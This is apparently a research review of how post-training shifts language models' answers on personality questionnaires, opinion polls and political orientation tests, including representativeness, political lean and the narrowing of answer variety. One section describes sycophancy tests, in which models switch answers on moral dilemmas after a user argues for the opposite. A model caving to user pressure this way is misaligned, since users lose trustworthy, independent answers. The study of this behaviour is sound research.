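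The distress scale has 24 items about feeling overwhelmed, losing control, bodily tension, shame, personal flaws and disreputable ambitions. Its items include "My emotions often feel overwhelming, as if they are beyond my control", "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". The warmth scale has 24 items about happiness, liking other people, getting absorbed in stories, inner dialogue, a sense of meaning and being oneself, such as "Even little things can make me happy". On each scale, agreeing with 20 of the items raises the score and agreeing with the other four lowers it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

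The researchers grouped items by how models' answers vary together, whereas a borrowed human test groups them by how people's answers do. They checked that the scales did not depend on particular sentences by writing three versions of every item: the original, a paraphrase and a new statement about the same kind of feeling. Across 41 models, scores on the same scale from different versions correlated at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. Repeating the original items eight months after the first study gave a correlation of 0.93.

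Those 41 were all chat models. The evidence for base models is weaker, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.62 on the distress scale and 0.69 on the warmth scale, both below the 0.70 that Serapio-García and colleagues required. A single general factor also explained both scales among base models. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that post-training separates two tendencies that pretraining leaves combined, though they note that base models' answers are also noisier.

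Base and post-trained models also received the questions in different formats. In a pilot with a base model, about 5 percent of answers were usable with the chat template and about 50 percent with plain text. The researchers therefore restricted base models to answering with a number on the scale, and queried post-trained models through their chat templates or a hosted service. Every shift they report combines the effects of post-training and this change of format.

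### Warmth rises and distress scatters

On the warmth scale, post-trained models scored an average of 0.20 higher than their base models (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.24), which equals 1.2 points on a seven-point answer scale. The score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average rose at all 11 organizations in the sample. The increase is large compared with the differences between base models, whose scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.12, estimated from the published percentiles.

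The distress scale rose by 0.04 on average, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.09, and the average was positive at seven organizations and not at the other four. Individual pairs moved by anything from −0.39 to +0.41. Six of them show how little one scale says about the other:

| Pair | Distress, base | Distress, post-trained | Warmth, base | Warmth, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
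| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Some of the scatter on the distress scale is probably noise in the base scores. Each model answered each item once, with random sampling. When the researchers repeated two items within a session, the two sets of answers correlated across models at only 0.25 and 0.49. If a model's answer to an item varies by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, its average over 24 items still varies by about 0.05. Several of the largest rises start from unusually low base scores. Ministral 3 3B began at 0.22, Qwen3.5-0.8B went from 0.18 to 0.52, and a version of PLLuM 12B, a Polish model, went from 0.21 to 0.62. Most post-trained models end up between 0.34 and 0.59, so a base model that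 scored low by chance will appear to have moved a long way.

Missing models may also bias the average. The researchers scored only models that gave at least 18 valid answers out of 24 on both scales, which excluded 23 models, all post-trained. Many of these were small, or specialised in code or mathematics, and could not keep to the format, but many of the missing answers were refusals. Refusing to rate a feeling such as tension is in effect declining to claim it, but a model that refuses too often is left out of the average instead of lowering it.

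Another problem is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with whatever the questionnaire states. Plisiecki and colleagues found that scores on both scales rise with yes-saying, with a correlation of about 0.6. But yes-saying cannot explain the whole rise in warmth, because warmth rose by 0.16 more than distress. Each scale has 20 items where agreeing raises the score and four where it lowers it, so a general increase in agreement should raise both scores by about the same amount.

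The distress result is harder to interpret for the same reason. After post-training, agreement with distress claims rose by 0.09 to 0.20 in every topic on the scale. Agreement also rose by 0.22 on the four items where agreeing lowers the distress score, such as "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated when things are not going smoothly." These changes partly cancelled out. The average shift of 0.04 might mean that the models' reported distress did not really change, or that a general rise in agreement hid a real move away from distress.

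### Answering as oneself and as a typical person

A model can score low on distress because it cannot produce statements of distress or because it will not make them about itself. To tell these apart, the researchers ran the inventory a second time, asking the model to answer as "a representative, average human being would". For the items where agreement means distress, they subtracted the model's ordinary answers from the second set and called the difference the self/human gap. A large positive gap means that the model attributes feelings to a typical person that it does not claim for itself.

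Among the 41 chat models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores agreed with distress items at 0.19 in their ordinary answers and at 0.47 when simulating a person. The quarter with the highest scores barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The low scorers evidently could describe a distressed person. The clearest case among matched pairs is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the gap between simulated-person and ordinary answers was −0.02 in the base version and 0.37 in the post-trained version.

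Plisiecki and colleagues explain this contrast by two proposed effects of post-training. In persona installation, post-training teaches the model to describe itself as warm and engaged, because the training examples reward this. In attribution gating, it discourages the model from claiming feelings or ambitions that developers consider unsafe, though the model can still attribute them to others. Installation would explain why warmth rises in nearly all models, and gating would explain why distress falls sharply in only some.

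The evidence that post-training generally causes gating is weaker. Base models, which no developer had trained to disclaim anything, already showed an average gap of 0.09. The median gap was 0.08 among base models and 0.04 among post-trained ones, so the typical post-trained model distinguished less between itself and a person.

The correlation between the gap and the distress score did change, from −0.45 among base models to −0.86 among post-trained ones. The researchers read this as a sign that a loose tendency had become a policy, but they acknowledge that the correlation for chat models is partly mechanical, because the gap is calculated from the distress score. If all models described the typical person the same way, the gap would be a constant minus each model's own score, and the correlation would be close to −1 whatever the reason for the differences. When the 41 chat models simulated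 a person, the spread of their scores was only 40 percent as wide as in their ordinary answers. Better instruction-following could therefore strengthen the correlation without any training about feelings.

It is also unclear who "oneself" refers to for a base model, because the ordinary prompt does not say who is answering and a base model, unlike a chat model, has not been trained to answer as an assistant.

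### Model size and the stages of post-training

Larger models had lower distress scores, but only among post-trained models. The correlation between the number of parameters and the distress score was −0.42 among post-trained models and 0.11, almost no relation, among base models. The change in score for each tenfold increase in parameters was about 0.10 lower among post-trained models than among base models. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that this is because companies set stricter limits on what their most capable models claim about themselves.

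Larger models also tend to be newer, so the researchers compared models of different sizes from the same family and generation. Among post-trained models, the larger ones scored lower in 11 of 14 such families. Base models showed no such trend. The researchers did not plan the test of size in advance, and they ask for a replication on new models.

They also acknowledge that they queried the largest models mostly through hosted services, which could affect the answers. They suggest that comparing sibling models reduces this problem, but it does so only in part, because siblings were not all run the same way. According to their list of models, they ran the Qwen3 assistants with up to 4 billion parameters on rented machines and those with 8 billion or more through a hosted service.

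For a few families the sample includes checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. The first number in each cell is the distress score and the second the warmth score:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.65 |
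| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.65 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.64 |

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the large changes in distress scores happen during supervised fine-tuning and that later stages refine the result without reversing it. OLMo 2 13B fits this well, although its base scores were exceptionally low on both scales. The reasoning model, Olmo 3 32B Think, fits less well. Its distress score fell by 0.09 in supervised fine-tuning and by another 0.08 in the final stage, and neither drop is large given the noise in a single run. In all three models, warmth jumped during supervised fine-tuning, and the final score was lower than the score after preference optimization.

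### Why neuroticism falls in one study and distress does not in the other

The neuroticism and distress scales overlap, since both cover tension, worry and emotions that get out of hand. Yet after post-training, neuroticism was lower in one study, while claims of distress were slightly higher in the other.

The choice of models does not explain the difference. Three of the six pairs that Han and colleagues tested are also among the 67: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their distress scores changed by +0.15, −0.06 and 0.00, an average of +0.03, which is close to the result for all 67. Model size would predict the opposite difference, since distress scores fall mainly in large post-trained models and the largest model in the six pairs has 8 billion parameters.

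There is more evidence that differences in laboratory policy explain the scatter among the 67 pairs. Distress scores fell by 0.06 to 0.17 in all four Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs (8 and 70 billion parameters) and rose by 0.11 to 0.37 in all three of Mistral's Ministral 3 pairs. In a sample of six pairs from four developers, one company's approach could sway the average. But laboratory policy would not explain why the Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 checkpoints show no fall on one questionnaire, while the group that includes the same checkpoints shows a fall on the other.

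Another possible explanation is the content of the items, because the distress scale includes some about laziness, power and women's reactions to remarks. Removing those items would not reverse the result, because scores on the items about overwhelming emotions and bodily tension rose by at least 0.09, like the rest.

The proportion of reverse-scored items, on which agreement lowers the score, affects the results. Three of the eight neuroticism items in the Big Five Inventory are reverse-scored, including "remains calm in tense situations", compared with only four of the 24 items on the distress scale. If post-training made a model agree more with every statement by the same amount, its distress score would rise by two-thirds of that amount and its neuroticism score by only a quarter. Given the changes by topic that Plisiecki and colleagues report, a scale balanced like the neuroticism items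 would have moved by between −0.03 and +0.04. This would remove most of the apparent rise in distress, but it would not produce a clear fall.

The difference in units could explain part of the conflict. Han and colleagues measure the fall in neuroticism in standard deviations of their own models' scores. If those scores lie close together, a fall of nearly one standard deviation could be only a fraction of a Likert point. Plisiecki and colleagues report raw differences on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same change would look modest.

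Finally, the two studies collected the base models' answers in different ways, and a shift of 0.04 is smaller than what a change of layout alone can cause.

Current evidence suggests that post-training makes models more willing to call themselves calm, but it is unclear whether it also makes them less willing to call themselves anxious. Reporting separate averages for the five neuroticism items where agreement raises the score and the three where it lowers it, for both the base and post-trained model in each pair, would settle much of the question.

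The evidence on pleasant traits is firmer. Statements about warmth toward other people and absorption in stories belong to the warmth scale, and similar statements count toward agreeableness and openness in the Big Five. Song and colleagues also found that benevolence rose on the values questionnaire, which is consistent with this evidence.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Han and colleagues also tested whether models that describe themselves as agreeable or self-controlled behave that way. They gave five behavioural measures to 12 post-trained models, the six small ones and six larger ones that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model is told that a bad card ends the game and decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. A word-sorting task measures stereotyping. One honesty measure compares the model's stated confidence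 with its accuracy, and another compares it with the confidence the model states when asked again. To measure sycophancy, they ask the model to answer a moral dilemma with yes or no, show it a user's argument for the opposite answer, and record how often it switches.

The researchers used studies of people to predict in advance which direction each trait should push each behaviour. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the predicted direction, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The share was highest for agreeableness, at 75 percent, and lowest for neuroticism, at 30 percent. Even agreeableness had inconsistent effects, since higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the large models, as it does in people, but with less among the small ones.

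Telling a model to be agreeable changed its questionnaire answers but barely changed its behaviour. Agreeableness scores clearly distinguished models with the instruction from models without it (the coefficient of 3.95 mentioned above), but sycophancy did not (0.03, p = 0.67). The one exception to the general pattern was Qwen3 235B, where 82 percent of all links, significant or not, went in the expected direction, clearly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 68 and 64 percent, but their confidence intervals included 50.

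Questionnaire scores from these models are therefore poor evidence of how they will behave. The result is less conclusive about whether the models have consistent tendencies. Within one model, the trait scores vary only because the researchers changed the system prompt, the temperature or the random draw, and post-training had already made those scores more uniform. Scores that hardly vary can predict very little. No base model took the behavioural tasks, so the study cannot connect a shift in scores to a shift in behaviour.

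In a later paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, members of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) point out that broad traits such as the Big Five predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people, and that the earlier tests put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. They compare the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which asks people whether they intend to do one particular thing and predicts what they do substantially better. For example, asking a model whether it would change its answer under pressure is closer to the sycophancy test than asking whether it has a forgiving nature.

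## Opinion surveys and the groups the answers resemble

Published opinion polls record the answers of thousands of people, along with their age, income, religion and political party. Researchers can therefore examine which groups a model's answers resemble, as well as how much those answers change after post-training.

Discussions of the results often merge three claims. One is that post-training changes a model's average opinion, for example by moving it to the political left. Another is that it brings the answers closer to those of particular groups, such as liberals or graduates. The third is that it erases differences between groups, so that a model answers much the same way whether a researcher asks it to speak as a Democrat or a Republican. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, if a model that was split on a question starts to give the most extreme answer every time,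 its average opinion moves a long way but may end up further from that of every group.

### From Pew polls to a test of models

Santurkar and colleagues built their test, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, driverless vehicles and trust in science. Each poll surveyed about 2,500 to 10,000 people from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly selecting postal addresses. The researchers kept Pew's wording where they could, but rewrote questions that made no sense on their own and dropped those that quoted the respondent's previous answer. The polls also record 12 traits of the respondents, including region, education, marital status and religious attendance, which the researchers used to define 60 groups.

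For each question, the researchers calculated the share of each group that chose each option, using Pew's weights to correct for over- or under-representation in the sample. They then computed each model's representativeness against all respondents and against each group. They gave a final option that hedges, such as "Neither", the average position of the other options because it has no natural place on a scale.

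No model can score 1 for every group, because the groups disagree with each other, so the human groups' own scores serve as a comparison. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. On a four-option question, a score 0.10 lower means the answers are on average about a third of the distance between neighboring options further away.

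### The nine models of 2023

The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are now several generations old. Santurkar and colleagues counted four as base models (ada, davinci, j1-grande and j1-jumbo) and five as tuned with human feedback. Most comparisons between them do not involve strictly matched pairs. The clearest pair is j1-grande and its instruction-tuned version, j1-grande-v2-beta, although the researchers warn that j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, which was not among the nine, and later improved it to make text-davinci-003. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 therefore mixes the effect of post-training with other differences between generations of models.

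These are the representativeness scores for some of the groups:

| Group | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
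| Less than high school | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.716 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes and little schooling, which may only reflect how evenly spread those groups' answers are. By contrast, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, high earners and postgraduates.

Text-davinci-003, the human-feedback model, was further than davinci from every group in the table. The score fell by 0.053 for liberals and by 0.111 for very conservative people. The model moved away from liberals less than from other groups, and only in that sense did it "move toward liberals". The j1-grande pair changed in the same direction by much smaller amounts. Its score fell by 0.027 for very conservative people and rose by 0.002 for liberals, and moderates remained the closest group. Santurkar and colleagues describe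 the tuned version as behaving much like a base model, so the large reordering depends on OpenAI's models, where the pairing is weakest.

OpenAI's tuned models most resembled groups that match the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Many of those workers were young and had a college degree. The researchers don't conclude that the workers' opinions passed into the models, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workers behind its commercial systems. The resemblance also didn't hold on every topic, as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion.

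Some of text-davinci-003's answers became almost unanimous, with more than 99 percent of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, although real Democrats hold a range of views. To see whose views it had converged on, the researchers adjusted each group's answers so that nearly all of them were the group's most common one, then repeated the comparison on contentious topics. The model matched the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would therefore have made it look highly representative of Democrats, although its full distribution of answers matches theirs poorly.

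Santurkar and colleagues name people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services as groups that all nine models represented poorly. This claim fits some of their scores better than others. The base model davinci scored 0.770 for people over 65 and 0.795 for those under 30, but text-davinci-003 scored almost the same for both, at 0.698 and 0.700. All four base models scored slightly higher for people who attend services more than once a week than for people who never attend, while all five tuned models scored slightly lower for the frequent attenders. These differences are small, between 0.001 and 0.018, but the direction changes in both companies' models.

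The base models put 13 to 21 percent of their probability on the refusal option, while the three larger OpenAI models tuned with human feedback put 2 to 4 percent on it. Among the people in the polls, the figure was 1.5 percent. An even split across five options would give refusal 20 percent, so the base models were probably spreading their probability across the answer letters rather than favoring refusal.

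### Resemblance to countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The paper measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average and, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignores the order of the options.

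The researchers tested one Anthropic assistant, trained with human feedback and a written set of principles. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The main results cover only the model after a fixed amount of training, so they don't show how much post-training changed its answers. The researchers also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This surprised them, because earlier work had found that the amount could considerably change scores on personality and political tests.

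Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, included the base models. They tested nine models descended from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, including versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven countries studied had answered. Every post-training procedure raised agreement with the United States relative to Jordan, China and Nigeria, but there was no clear change relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia.

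The measure is the difference between two agreement scores, so a model's answers could move away from all seven countries and still show a relative shift toward the United States. The result is still closer to a matched comparison than the scores for OpenAI's models, because each chat model has a known base model.

American raters don't fully explain the pattern either. For three of the four chat models, the preference ratings came from GPT-4, so human raters could have influenced that stage only indirectly. One of the three, Starling, used a reward model that rated 99.4 percent of other countries more negatively than the United States on questions from Reddit. Ryan and colleagues found no sign that this bias had carried over to the language model trained with it.

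These findings don't necessarily conflict with the lack of an effect in the Anthropic model. Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, while Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of post-training. Anthropic's principles also encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

### Political tests and the apparent neutrality of base models

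Political orientation tests place a respondent on scales such as left to right, so they can show which way the average opinion moved. Representativeness doesn't show this directly because it measures distance from people's opinions. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. On the Political Compass Test, which scores both axes from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis (left of centre) and −4.19 on the social axis (toward the libertarian end). Most of the other tests also placed the chat models left of centre, though the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. The base models scored very close to the centre.

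Rozado's results don't establish that base models are politically neutral and that post-training moves them left, because 42 percent of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. Rozado had already added endings such as "I select the answer:" to the prompts to get usable replies. In a rerun without the endings, at a lower temperature and with longer replies allowed, the invalid share rose to 60 percent.

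Even the replies that counted as valid were hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 matched each reply to one of the test's answers, and Rozado checked a sample by hand. In that sample, the automated and manual matches agreed for 93 percent of the chat models' replies but only 56 percent of the base models'. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by picking answers at random, and Rozado calls the base results inconclusive.

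Rozado also retried each invalid reply up to ten times, which hides the problem in the final score. If every attempt had an independent 42 percent chance of failing, all ten would fail on about one item in 6,000, so a base model could produce a complete set of answers even if it often wrote nonsense.

By a rough calculation, replacing 44 percent of a respondent's answers with random ones would shrink a true score of −3.7 to about −2.1. Errors in matching the replies could therefore hide a mild lean, but they could hide one as large as the chat models' only if the base models' replies also had little to do with the questions. A score near the centre can also come from strong views that cancel out or from consistently moderate ones. Rozado thinks cancellation better describes the base models.

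*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sets up the Political Compass questions so that a model responding only to their format ends up at the centre. A score near the centre therefore mainly indicates weak evidence of a political leaning. Larger instruction-tuned models mostly landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The researchers interpret this as a tendency among models capable enough to respond to the statements reliably, not as proof that every version has a stable ideology.

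Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used free text to get around the multiple-choice format. The study covered 20 chat models and six base models and compared three features of what they wrote:

- how often they used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress;
- whether their policy recommendations leaned left or right;
- how positively they described 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

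On all three, base models leaned slightly left and chat models leaned further left. On the orientation tests, base models again scored near the centre, although the prompts now included example questions and answers to teach them the format. Every base model had a lower overall bias score than every chat model.

These measures give better evidence of a mild left lean in base models than the tests do, but each has a weakness. Phrases that Democrats favour, such as "domestic violence" and "minimum wage", may simply be more common in everyday English. GPT-4o mini, itself a chat model, judged the recommendations and descriptions, so any slant in its judgments would affect the results. In both studies, Rozado also raises the possibility that base models' incoherent text makes their lean look smaller than it is. If so, post-training revealed part of the lean instead of adding it.

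*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) covers three open model families and finds that left-leaning documents are 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in every pretraining and post-training dataset it examines. Either stage could therefore produce a left lean. In the 2024 study, Rozado also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of partisan text and moved its scores to the left or the right, depending on the text. This shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning can set the direction of a model's lean, but not that ordinary post-training works the same way.

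### Matched pairs from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare base models directly with their own post-trained versions, and they don't all find a move to the left. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), researchers tested three pairs from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on political positions taken from politicians' social media posts. Neutral answers became more common after instruction tuning in all three:

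| Family | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the models to be more politically neutral. Extra neutral answers pull a model's average toward the middle even if its other answers lean the same way as before. They also lower agreement, the study's measure of how consistent a model's stances are. For Gemma-3-12B, agreement fell from 60.8 to 49.5 percent, but it barely changed with neutral and unsure answers left out, going from 67.8 to 68.2. For Qwen2.5-14B, agreement fell from 56.5 to 54.2, but with those answers left out it rose from 63.0 to 70.3, so the model took a side less often but was more consistent when it did.

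In the Swiss comparison by Haller and colleagues, the effect of instruction tuning on average opinion depended on model size. Across the seven target questions, the average gap between the base Llama 3.1 8B and the politicians was 12.8 percentage points, and instruction tuning widened it to 28.7. The 8B model's "yes" answers fell from 790 to 566 out of 1,222. For the 70B pair, the average gap hardly changed, from 9.2 to 9.4 points, although answers to single questions did shift, such as the reversal on the stay-at-home parent. The base OLMo model always answered "no", and the instruction-tuned version answered "yes" only 66 times.

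*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Faulborn et al., 2025) reports that base models often take relatively neutral political positions, while instruction-tuned models lean further left on economic and cultural questions. This agrees with the orientation tests, and several studies have found that chat models from many companies lean left on such tests. The evidence that the lean grew during post-training is weaker, because it usually depends on a base model's score, which noise pulls toward the centre. The neutral positions that Faulborn and colleagues found in base models are open to the same doubt.

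### Whether models still distinguish between groups

The claim that post-training erases differences between groups needs a different test, one that names the group in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tested 22 groups this way on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member, and kept whichever worked best for each question. All the models except ada came somewhat closer to the groups' answers, but they still matched some groups better than others.

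With these prompts, davinci scored 0.828 for liberals and 0.845 for conservatives, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 and 0.748. The base model matched both groups better, even liberals, the ideological group that text-davinci-003 resembled most by default. But davinci may have scored higher mostly because it spread its answers widely, so its scores don't necessarily show that it distinguished between the groups.

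A post-trained model can also exaggerate differences between countries. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "Morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9 percent and "Morally acceptable" 0.5 percent. In the survey, about 31 percent of both Russians and Americans chose "Morally unacceptable", and 42.1 percent of Russians chose "Morally acceptable".

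Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested whether further training can make models match groups' answers more closely. They trained models on 3,229 Pew questions, each paired with a description of a group and the distribution of that group's answers. The training objective, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises a model for giving low probability to an answer that many people in the group chose. They then tested the models on OpinionQA, whose polls they had excluded from training, and on questions from the General Social Survey.

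One experiment used a matched pair, Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The figures are Wasserstein distances from the groups' real answers, so lower is better:

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before survey training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model, before survey training | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model, after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model, after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
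| Even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Another sample of people from the same group | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before the survey training, the base model was barely better than an even split, and the chat model was much worse. Suh and colleagues attribute the chat model's result to its tendency to put high probability on one option letter, such as "A". Much of the decline may therefore come from how the model answers multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence that the model has lost information about the groups.

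After survey training, the base and chat models matched the groups' answers almost equally well on OpinionQA, though the base model kept an advantage on the other survey. The chat model could evidently still learn to make good predictions after post-training. But the survey data also taught both models about the groups, so the chat model's improvement doesn't prove that it had kept the base model's knowledge of them. In the three smaller models tested with different amounts of data, a quarter of the data gave 72 to 78 percent of the full gain, which is consistent with some of the knowledge already being there.

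A model could also score better by predicting the general public more accurately while ignoring the group named in the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers compared the model's answers for each education level with the real answers of every other level. Among people, answers differ more as the levels get further apart. The base Llama 2 7B showed no such pattern when the prompt named a level, so post-training had no visible group differences to erase. After survey training, the model showed a pattern much like the human one, even though the training data covered only two of the six levels, people without a high school diploma and college graduates.

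Part of that success could be interpolation, since three of the untrained levels lie between the trained ones. Age is a harder case because the training data contained no age groups. Survey training still closed, on average, 44.7 percent of the gap between the starting model and the human limit for the four age groups. That figure measures accuracy for each age group, not whether the answers changed with the age in the prompt, so it may partly reflect the general improvement. Suh and colleagues did find the human-like pattern of differences for other traits as well.

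## How far the variety of answers shrinks

After post-training, a model often gives nearly the same answer every time researchers repeat an opinion poll or personality questionnaire. This narrowing can change the model's scores even if its preferred answer stays the same.

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of models' answers on two tests. One was a set of 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in both the United States and Japan had answered. The other was the Machine Personality Inventory, in which respondents rate on a five-point scale how accurately each of 120 items, such as "Make friends easily", describes them. The human data for the inventory are about 600,000 responses from 240 countries. The researchers used constrained scoring, and put a few example questions in the prompt to teach the base models to reply with a letter. They chose the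 example answers at random and averaged over five prompts so that no single set of examples would skew the result.

Each cell in the table below lists the base model's figure first and the post-trained model's second. The distances are Jensen–Shannon distances from the human answers, where 0 means identical.

| Pair | Distance, US opinions | Distance, Japanese opinions | Distance, personality | Entropy, opinions | Entropy, personality |
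|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.32 | 1.38 / 1.15 | 1.40 / 1.02 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.48 | 1.38 / 0.67 | 1.40 / 0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.51 | 1.20 / 0.61 | 1.04 / 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 1.19 / 0.51 | 1.22 / 0.73 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.56 | 1.40 / 0.81 | 1.47 / 0.41 |
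| davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.44 | 1.24 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.90 |

The researchers report 100 percent more entropy in the base models than in the post-trained ones. In their own figures, the ratio averages about 1.8 across the six pairs on each test, so "about twice" is reasonable but slightly high. The OpenAI pair is the one exception, because its base model's personality answers varied less than the post-trained model's. This pair is also the weakest evidence, since the researchers could not confirm that GPT-3.5 Turbo came from davinci-002.

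People's answers to the opinion questions had an entropy of 0.99 in the United States and 0.96 in Japan. Every base model's answers were more varied than that, and every post-trained model's answers except Alpaca's were less varied. On the personality inventory, people's answers had an entropy of 1.23. Some base models were above that figure and others below it, while all the post-trained models were below it.

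The distance from people's opinions rose in all six pairs, though by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the OpenAI pair. For comparison, American and Japanese answers are 0.26 apart, which is closer than any model, base or post-trained, was to either country's answers.

A greater distance could mean that post-trained models favour the wrong answers, or only that they favour some answer too strongly. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the entropy the same but breaks any link between an answer's content and its probability. For the Japanese opinions, shuffling raised the distance from 0.40 to 0.51 for the base Llama 2 13B and from 0.55 to 0.68 for the chat version, so both models had some information about which answers people prefer. But the gap between the two models was 0.15 before shuffling and 0.17 after it. Because the gap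 remained when the probabilities no longer depended on the answers' content, it must come mostly from narrowing. The other pairs look much the same on the opinion questions. The researchers conclude only that entropy explains part of the similarity to people and that content may explain another part.

How much variety a model loses depends on the fine-tuning recipe. Alpaca and Tulu were both made by supervised fine-tuning of the original LLaMA on instructions, yet Alpaca kept 83 percent of the base model's entropy on opinion questions and Tulu kept 49 percent.

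### One answer that covers several views

With constrained scoring, a model has to choose among the listed letters, so it can't reply that the question is disputed and set out both sides, as many assistants do when they can write freely.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variety that this format does not separate. A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers, sampled many times, match the spread of answers in some population. It is Overton-pluralistic if a single reply presents all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.) Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents want to ban cars from the centre. A distributionally pluralistic model would argue for the ban in 60 of 100 conversations and against it in 40, so each resident would hear one side. An Overton-pluralistic model would give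 every resident much the same reply, covering both sides. If we measure variety by the stance each reply takes, the Overton-pluralistic model has an entropy of zero, the same as a model that always says yes.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for this trade-off in Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They asked each model 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, drew five replies per question, and had GPT-4 label each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat model gave far more "both" replies, and its five replies to a question agreed with each other much more often.

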